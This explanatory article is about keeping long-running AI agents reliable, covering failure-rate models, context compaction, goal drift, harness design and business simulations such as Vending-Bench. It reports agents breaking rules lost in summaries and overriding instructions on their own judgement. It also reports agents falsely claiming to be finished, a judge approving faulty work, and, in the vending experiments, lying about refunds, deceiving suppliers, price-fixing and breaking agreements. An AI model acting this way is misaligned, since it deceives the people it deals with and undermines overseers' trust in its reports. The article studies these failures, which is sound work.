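The model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR had put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to the prediction given the noise. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The model did not fit human results. People completed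 about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict well under 1% for the 12-hour tasks.

Later models fitted less well too. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which adds a number k to Ord's formula:

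S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's constant-rate model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. For people, k was about 0.37. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

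The choice of curve matters a great deal at the extremes. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon from the worked example, the three curves give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing the 40-hour port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 24% |
| METR's curve | 1.5 hours | 44 seconds | 31% |

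The 99% horizons in the last two rows agree only because of the numbers in this example. Ord notes that on real data the Weibull curve can give a 99% horizon one-twentieth of METR's figure. Hamilton found that each of the two curves fitted better for seven models, so the data don't favour either.

### Do agents become safer or riskier as a task goes on?

Hamilton's result comes from a success curve, which compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one task from start to finish. It therefore can't show that an agent still on course at midnight will probably be fine by morning.

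Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 40 hours on the rest. It completes 72% of 4-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on every task, it would complete 4% of 40-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The agent seems to get more reliable as it works, although its failure rate on any given task never changes. Ord warned of this in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

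Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao found no sign of a falling failure rate in METR's repeated runs, and for five leading models in the older data the rate seemed to rise. That conclusion holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, so Zhao tested an assumption of this kind directly.

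In the test, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, received a starting number and two lists, and had to repeatedly multiply by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. It got 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but got the same 24 steps right in only 72% when they were the first half of a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. These are small models doing arithmetic, and nobody knows how large the effect is for a leading agent on real work. But in both models, the assumption that a task's length doesn't affect its early steps was wrong, and this error makes failure rates appear to rise during a task when they may not. It is therefore still unknown whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

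### Copying earlier mistakes

A step could be harder late in a run because the context is longer, or because it contains the agent's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. To test execution alone, they gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total.

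All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns right in a row. Even a constant error rate would compound over that many turns, but the model's accuracy on individual turns was also falling.

The researchers then replaced the model's past answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. In models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), length alone had little effect, but past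 errors still lowered accuracy.

Thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers, and the software removed earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn was almost a fresh start. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without thinking managed no more than six.

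Later work suggests that thinking only partly solves the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with failed attempts in their context. Performance typically dropped by 10% to 20%, though less for the leading models. Labelling the failed attempt as wrong didn't prevent this, because the new solutions still resembled it. The earlier result may differ because the models saw only a wrong total, which gives them much less to imitate than a page of faulty reasoning.

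Deleting the mistakes from the history helped the non-thinking models in the adding task, where the mistakes existed only in the conversation. It hurts when the error remains outside the conversation, which is the main finding of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). In the payroll port, for example, a faulty salary module is still on the disk after the harness has deleted every mention of it, and the agent no longer knows that anything is wrong with it.

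### Long contexts and forgotten rules

Engineers often call the decline in performance as the context grows "context rot". In Zhao's arithmetic test, longer lists in the prompt caused most of the decline for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the problem as a new task, with the correct intermediate number, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

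The effect is hard to find in large models doing realistic work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models. They varied how full the context could get before the harness summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether their contexts got fuller or were summarised more often, though the study never filled more than 38% of their million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when summaries were rare but 0.38 when they were frequent.

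Salle and colleagues think agents survive compaction so well because their progress is saved on disk. An agent that forgets what it has written can open the file. The ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues relied on the same principle.

Rules often exist only in the conversation, so an agent can lose them when the conversation is summarized. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the agent had to write an original implementation without copying the original program or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If that pattern holds for the payroll port, the agent is more likely to forget that it must not touch the live salary database than to forget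 that it is building a payroll program.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules that are lost in compaction. Each scenario began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Three other AI models checked a sample of 81 summaries for the rule. Agents broke it 40% of the time when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it.

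Violation rates ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Most of the difference came from the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in about half of its runs when it worked from a summary written by the DeepSeek model. Compaction did much less damage to rules that the models follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, than to arbitrary company rules such as a spending limit. Chen used deliberately short summaries and requests designed to break the rules, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary work. Still, the experiment shows how an agent can break a rule without any change in the model or the request. Nobody would see it happen, because the agent can't detect that it has lost the rule.

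### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. No stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy clients and colleagues. All of these messages favoured the other goal, but none told the agent to change course.

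The drift score was the share of the budget that an agent put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. All four models, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted. When the agents were given a plain statement of the profit goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

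The stronger wording wasn't enough in another version, where the agent pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of chasing profit. Even after 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks, but it sometimes failed to sell all of the old ones. Agents were generally worse at undoing their earlier choices than at making the right new ones.

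To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This produced little drift, so distance from the instruction was not the main problem. Replacing only the agent's own past messages with nonsense produced much more drift. The agents seemed to be continuing their earlier pattern of behaviour, much as Sinha's models continued their wrong sums. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

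*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under the pressure in 30 quarters. But when they took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini and had the record of its drift in their context, many of them continued in the wrong direction. Some identified the correct goal and still failed to sell the wrong stocks. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. This matters for any harness in which one agent continues another's work, especially if the first agent is cheaper.

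Coding agents also drift, in a direction that depends on the values they learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that they readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either. The pressure came from comments in the code, and violations tended to increase over time. If an engineer tells an overnight agent to leave encryption out of a test version, the agent might have added it by morning. That may be harmless, but the agent would have put its own judgement above the instruction, and a check in the first hour might have missed it.

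### Which causes better models have reduced

Better models make fewer errors in individual steps. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) compared several generations of models on questions about data and found that mistakes in using tools or running code became rarer as the models improved. Drift under ordinary pressure has also nearly disappeared in the trading simulation, and thinking has made models less likely to copy mistakes.

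The causes that persist mostly involve information that is missing from the context or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors on the data questions came mainly from a lack of information about its environment, and a short set of notes compiled beforehand raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points. Better reasoning also can't recover a company rule that a summary has deleted, though a better summary could have kept it. GLM-5.1's results suggest that some models already write better summaries, so this problem may shrink too. Inherited drift is harder to judge, because the newest model in that experiment was GPT-5.1 and current models may do better.

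Errors that the agent doesn't notice are probably the hardest cause of failure to eliminate. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than any in the drift experiments, mistook a fault in its own experiment for a finding. Ma and colleagues gave each part of a task to an agent with a fresh context and had a separate agent check the result. Success on a benchmark of computer work rose from 52% to 81% with the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus. Both the contexts and the checking changed, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone, but the model was evidently capable of many tasks it had been failing.

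## How memory, planning and tests keep a run on course

Harnesses for long runs keep the goal and the record of progress in files, have the agent work in short pieces, and test each piece before the agent starts the next. If a summary leaves out a rule, the harness can put the rule back into the agent's context. Harnesses differ mainly in how many agents they use and how much each agent carries over from earlier work.

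### The algorithm of a long run

For the payroll port, the procedure could look like this:

1. The engineer writes the goal, the rules and the definition of "finished" in a file, and the harness puts that file into every new context. Otherwise a summary may drop the ban on touching the live salary database.
2. An agent divides the port into pieces small enough for one context, such as the overtime module, and writes down how to test each one. Otherwise it takes on everything at once and loses track.
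3. The agent starts each piece by reading a short progress file that lists what works, what remains and which approaches failed. Otherwise it repeats dead ends.
4. The agent does the piece and runs the tests, and moves on only when they pass. Otherwise later modules build on a faulty one.
5. The agent saves the code and updates the progress file. Otherwise a crash at three in the morning costs the whole night's work.
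6. The full test suite or a second model decides whether the port is finished. If it isn't, the run returns to step 3. Otherwise the agent may declare success too early.
7. The harness stops the run when the budget is gone, and pauses it when the agent needs an answer. Otherwise a stuck agent spends money until morning.

Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial for academic labs, follows this pattern with one main agent and two text files. One file holds the instructions, and the other is a progress file that serves as a lab notebook. Its most important entries are the failed approaches and why they failed. The tutorial also recommends a "Ralph loop". Whenever the agent stops, the loop restarts it and prompts it to check whether it is really done. Without the loop, agents sometimes stop partway through a task with an excuse such as "It's getting late, let's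 pick back up again tomorrow".

Progress files have to stay short and current, or reading them fills the context again. In the ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues, the main agent woke at intervals it set, read its files, acted, and saved the new state to them. The harness kept each session open until the agent had saved the new state. The agent rewrote each file instead of adding to it, and it never read more than forty lines of any log.

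Sometimes a written rule isn't enough. Some of the worker agents in that run stopped watching a training job before it had finished, which left expensive machines idle. The main agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The rule was then built into the harness, which prevented a worker from stopping while its job was running, and the problem did not come back.

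### Compaction or a fresh context

When the context fills up, the harness can compact it into a summary from which the same agent continues, or start a new agent with an empty context and a set of notes. Compaction is simpler and preserves more continuity. A fresh start takes time and tokens because each new agent has to learn how the project is organized, and it works only if the notes contain everything that matters.

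An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work prematurely as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, which the engineer calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, so the model needed fresh starts. The problem was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineer dropped the fresh starts and ran one continuous session with compaction. The better method can therefore change from one model to the next.

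A fresh context also helps an agent that is stuck. In one task that Ma and colleagues studied, a dialog box in a network-analysis program stopped responding. An agent with one continuous context noticed this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. With the new harness, the notes recorded the failure and the evidence still missing. The next agents went straight to that evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

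### One agent or several roles

Many harnesses divide the work among a planner that breaks it into tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides whether the result is acceptable. An engineer at Anthropic added a separate judge because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Before building each feature, the worker agreed with the judge on a list of behaviours to test (one part of the program had 27). The judge then clicked through the running program as a user would.

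The engineer gave a single agent and this three-role harness, both using Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked fine, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison can't show which role made the difference, because it was only one pair of runs and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features.

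At first, the judge found real faults, decided they didn't matter, and approved the work anyway. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its instructions. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the worker no longer needed the job divided into features, and the judge checked only finished builds. In a four-hour, $124 run that built a music program, the judge still noticed that the record button didn't record. The engineer thinks that every part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date quickly.

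Cursor tried several ways of dividing the work on its browser among agents before one succeeded, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one design, equal agents coordinated through a shared file that each had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. They also chose small, safe tasks, since no agent was responsible for the hard ones. In a later design, one lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged everything. That agent stopped at random and claimed to be finished when it wasn't.

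In Cursor's final design, planners write no code. A planner can hand part of its area to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a report that includes its doubts. Lin removed the agent that had checked and merged everyone's code, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. He also stopped requiring every saved change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system. This relaxes step 4 of the procedure for speed, and it works only if other agents soon find the errors. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, and suggests a final clean-up before release.

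Sixteen agents worked without a planner to build Anthropic's C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that an agent claimed a task by creating a small text file, and that the version-control system Git rejected a second claim on the same task. These locks probably worked, while Cursor's failed, because each compiler agent locked only its own task, not a file that every agent needed.

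The arrangement stopped working when the agents had to compile the Linux operating system. Until then, hundreds of tests had failed for separate reasons, so each agent could work on a different one. With Linux, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having the new compiler handle only a random subset of the Linux files, while GCC, an established compiler, handled the rest. Each agent got a different subset, so the agents found different bugs.

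The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem also lost track of the project at first. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform where every theorem is a separate item in a shared graph that shows which theorems depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, says the agents had previously duplicated one another's work. The platform stores each theorem's statement apart from its proof (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). An agent can therefore build on a theorem that another agent hasn't proved yet, and a change to one proof doesn't force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it.

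Not all work can be split up like this. Anthropic's tutorial describes a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. A small error in one of its modules distorts the results of the next, so one agent did most of the work, going through the program in order. The payroll port is in between, because the tax module depends on the salary module but the printed payslips can wait until both are done.

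### How much a harness adds

The fairest way to measure a harness is to keep the model the same and change only the harness. Ma and colleagues did this with their fresh-context workers and separate auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change anything. A manager keeps the task list and marks a piece as complete only on the auditor's evidence. They compared this with the same model in an ordinary harness:

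| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary harness | New harness | Tokens compared with the ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix screen and command-line work | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 52% | 81% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 70% | 77% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 office-style tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 3 tasks | 9 tasks | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
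| OSWorld 2.0, a subset of 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 tasks | 12 tasks | not reported |

The OSWorld comparisons are weaker than the others. The baseline agents took one action at a time on the screen, while agents in the new harness could also use the command line, so better tools may explain some of the gain.

The harness helped most on tasks with many interdependent parts to keep track of. It helped less, and sometimes hurt, on short analytical problems, since an auditor that rejects a wrong answer can't make the model able to find the right one. The effect on token use also depended on the model. On 17 game-related tasks, Qwen used three times as many tokens with the harness, but Opus used a third fewer, presumably because it needed fewer attempts at each piece. Qwen scored 0.73 on these tasks in the new harness and Opus scored 0.68 in the ordinary one, so the harness mattered more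 here than the choice between the two models.

Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reports that its long-running agents, which propose a plan and wait for approval before starting, produced much larger code changes than other agents, and that users accepted these changes about as often. But users chose which agent got each job, so the two groups of changes aren't directly comparable.

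### Goal and loop commands

Pinggy's *Claude Code /loop, /goal, and Codex Goal Mode* (2026) describes commands now built into Claude Code and Codex that save engineers from building the outer loop by hand. In Claude Code, /loop repeats an instruction on a timer, which suits jobs such as checking whether a build has finished. The /goal command keeps the agent working until a condition is true. After every turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation to check whether the condition has been met, and if it hasn't, the agent starts another turn.

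The small model doesn't run commands or open files, so "the old test suite passes" is a usable condition for the payroll port only if the agent runs the suite and prints the result where the small model can read it. The command also doesn't change the agent's permissions, so under the default settings the overnight port could stall at the first command that needs approval.

Codex also has a /goal command, intended for work that lasts hours or days. The agent itself judges whether it has met the goal, which brings back the problem of agents that praise their own work. If the token budget runs out, Codex finishes the current turn rather than leaving a file half edited, and it writes a progress report.

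### Training a model for long tasks

Developers can also train the model itself to keep going. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take an agent about 12 hours. The training examples were runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were too long for the model's context window, so the researchers cut each run into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. This taught the model to continue from the task, the paper and a recent stretch of work, which is roughly what its context contains during a real run.

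This raised KLong's score on PaperBench, which tests how well models reproduce papers, from 38.6 to 55.9 and lengthened its average run from 115 turns to 733. Reinforcement learning then added 6.7 points. Whole runs were too long to train on, so the researchers began with a short time limit and extended it in stages. The final score of 62.6 was well above the 51.3 of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model almost ten times as large, but below the 69.8 of the Claude model KLong had learned from. KLong also improved on other benchmarks, including bug fixing, so its training taught it more than how to reproduce papers. It still relied on its harness, which made it read the paper and at first blocked the command for ending the task.

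### The main demonstrations

These are the companies' own figures for the best-known long runs:

| Run | Length | Scale | What people supplied | Defects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 2 weeks | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions, just under $20,000 | Goal, parts of the design, harness, tests | Slow compiled programs, and GCC still does one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs |
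| Big Bang solver (Anthropic) | A few days, with several restarts | One main agent | Goal, accuracy target, reference program | Not ready for production use |
| Web browser (Cursor) | 1 week | Hundreds of agents at once, 10 million tool calls | Instructions, revised between runs | Imperfect code, not meant for outside users |
| Reproduction of a research result (Salesforce) | 10 days | 438 worker sessions, 2,215 hours of graphics-processor time | Goal, budget, answers to 25 escalations | One run, in which the test environment needed four redesigns |
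| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | Dozens of agents, 6 billion output tokens | One-line goal, platform, comments on priorities | Repetitive code that is hard to read and maintain |

People did little of the programming in either project, but they did much of the work of finding out why earlier attempts had failed, and the runs look less autonomous when that work is counted. Lin says that the browser system needed no intervention once it had started. But an earlier version had settled on an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, and agents had used outside libraries that they should have replaced with their own code. Lin rewrote the instructions to prevent this. Carlini also left the agents alone while they worked, but he spent most of his effort on their tests. When new features kept breaking old ones late in the project, he added an automatic check that blocked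 such changes.

The compiler also shows how much the model matters. Carlini had set the same task for earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. Opus 4.6's compiler could, though Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining defects without fully succeeding. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code, was generally impressed, and concluded that design and stewardship matter more once AI does the implementation.

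In the ten-day reproduction, an agent with no memory of the earlier discussion reviewed plans and evidence 30 times and made seven critical findings. One was that agents could pass a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. The main agent also supervised its workers closely when they got stuck. After three sessions, training a large model still took 958 seconds per step, with no explanation. The main agent then listed six possible causes and sent a worker new directions every half hour, and the time fell to 180 seconds.

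People had already found the mathematics for the Fermat proof, whereas recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, as Anthropic notes, produced new mathematics. Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument and wrote out every step for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, he notes that he had been formalising a different, modern route. The agents decided how to break the argument down and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, constantly revised their estimates. One agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that the plan had estimated would take weeks.

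The defects of the Fermat proof come largely from dividing the work into separate pieces. Because agents proved each theorem in isolation, about two in five theorem statements in the files repeat another one word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Carlini also found duplicate code in the compiler and gave one agent the job of merging it.

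### Why the striking runs had an automatic check

Nearly all of these runs had a way to find errors without a person. The compiler had test suites and GCC, the Big Bang solver had an established program to match, and the Salesforce agent had a published result to reproduce. The Fermat proof was checked with Lean. Lean was also used to check another large result of 2026, in which, Quanta Magazine reports, 10,000 OpenAI agents directed by the company's mathematicians showed that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". The browser had the weakest check of success, and its quality is the hardest to judge.

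Checking each proof matters because even rare errors accumulate. The Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems. If agents proved each one correctly 99.9% of the time and nothing caught the errors, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a wrong proof, so the agent only has to try again. Agents can also build on one another's theorems without having to trust whoever proved them, which makes it useful to add more agents.

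Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. In Prove2Me, people therefore check the main goal, its definitions and a few milestones, and agents invent everything in between. A badly chosen intermediate theorem can waste effort but can't make the final result false. In the Fermat run, agents also checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent started proving it.

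The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem pass. A second checker, written separately, is unlikely to have the same bug. Anthropic ran one on the full proof, and it accepted every part.

Where no automatic check exists, a model can judge the work, but its verdict is less certain. An engineer at Anthropic had agents design web pages and wrote criteria for a model to score their originality and quality. Scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike. More rounds are clearly worthwhile only if the judge can tell which version is better.

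Selective publication probably also explains part of the pattern. Companies prefer to publish results that outsiders can verify, so they are less likely to publish failed or doubtful runs on vaguer tasks. The demonstrations are good evidence that agents can sustain days of work when a machine can check it, but much weaker evidence about other work.

The payroll port is one of the checkable jobs, since the old program can serve as the reference, as GCC did for the compiler. The harness can run both programs on several years of real salaries and report every payslip that differs by a cent or more. This would catch the overtime module's inexact arithmetic by morning. It wouldn't catch a mistake that the old program also makes, and it can't show whether the engineer will be able to maintain the new code.

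## Experiments in which AI agents run a business

In the payroll port, the agent can compare its work with the old program, and the job ends when the tests pass. An agent has much less guidance when it runs a business. No test suite can show that $2.50 was the right price for a can of cola, and a bad order may look fine until the drinks fail to sell three weeks later, after the agent has made hundreds of other decisions. Suppliers bargain and sometimes cheat, and competitors undercut the agent's prices. The work also has no natural end, because the vending machine keeps needing to be restocked. Running a business therefore tests whether an agent can stay coherent without the automatic checks that most of the best-known long runs rely on.

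### Vending-Bench

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested an agent on a series of easy decisions. They gave it $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for wholesalers and ordered from them by email, and another AI model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A subagent filled the machine and collected the cash in place of a person. Each day the simulator calculated sales from the prices, the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products.

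The agent could keep unlimited notes, but its context held only 30,000 tokens. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours of real time. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, o3-mini $907, and GPT-4o $335, which is less than it started with. One person who didn't know the task beforehand played for five hours and finished with $844. Sonnet's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

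Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told its subagent to stock the goods. They often arrived later in the day, so the subagent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents rarely waited:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. The account still held $476.
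- o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, and later began typing out the names of tools instead of calling them. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave it one second to pay before "total legal destruction". The goods had arrived after Haiku's only check of the inventory.

Some agents did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but much later it reread a delivery email, noticed the date and resumed selling.

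A full context doesn't explain these failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context filled up, and across nine models there was almost no correlation between when the context filled up and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context. The long spirals resemble the way models copy mistakes from their own history, though Backlund and Petersson didn't test that explanation.

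### A simulated year, with competitors

The second version lasts a full simulated year and, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is simply the money in the account at the end. These averages, over five or six runs per model, come from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and, for the last two models, from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*:

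| Model | Money after one year, from $500 (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,500 |

Leading agents can evidently keep a simulated business profitable for a year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra earned, but nobody seems to have earned that much in an actual run.

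Hard bargaining also raises the scores, and in many cases so does deception. Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and lied to suppliers about its past purchases. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 all deceived suppliers too. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

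In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. In one game, the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese-language site TechFeed. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business on its own initiative and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic used its own standard audits and the Arena scores agents only on money.

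Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 pursued money consistently but did not hold to its earlier commitment against price fixing. The model first ruled out the practice as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

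Agents can score well without deception. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer, and it beat Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and refunded nobody. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the lower earnings mainly to incompetence. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, and it often left the machine mostly empty. It also rewrote its strategy notes about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping versions.

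Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs set it to think less. At the highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which led to more than twice as many compactions. Andon Labs suspects that these compactions made the agent forget more. If so, extra thinking can hurt performance over a long run even when it improves each decision.

### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* gave an agent the same kind of job in a real office. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

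Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than they had cost, which caused its steepest loss. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could get it for free.

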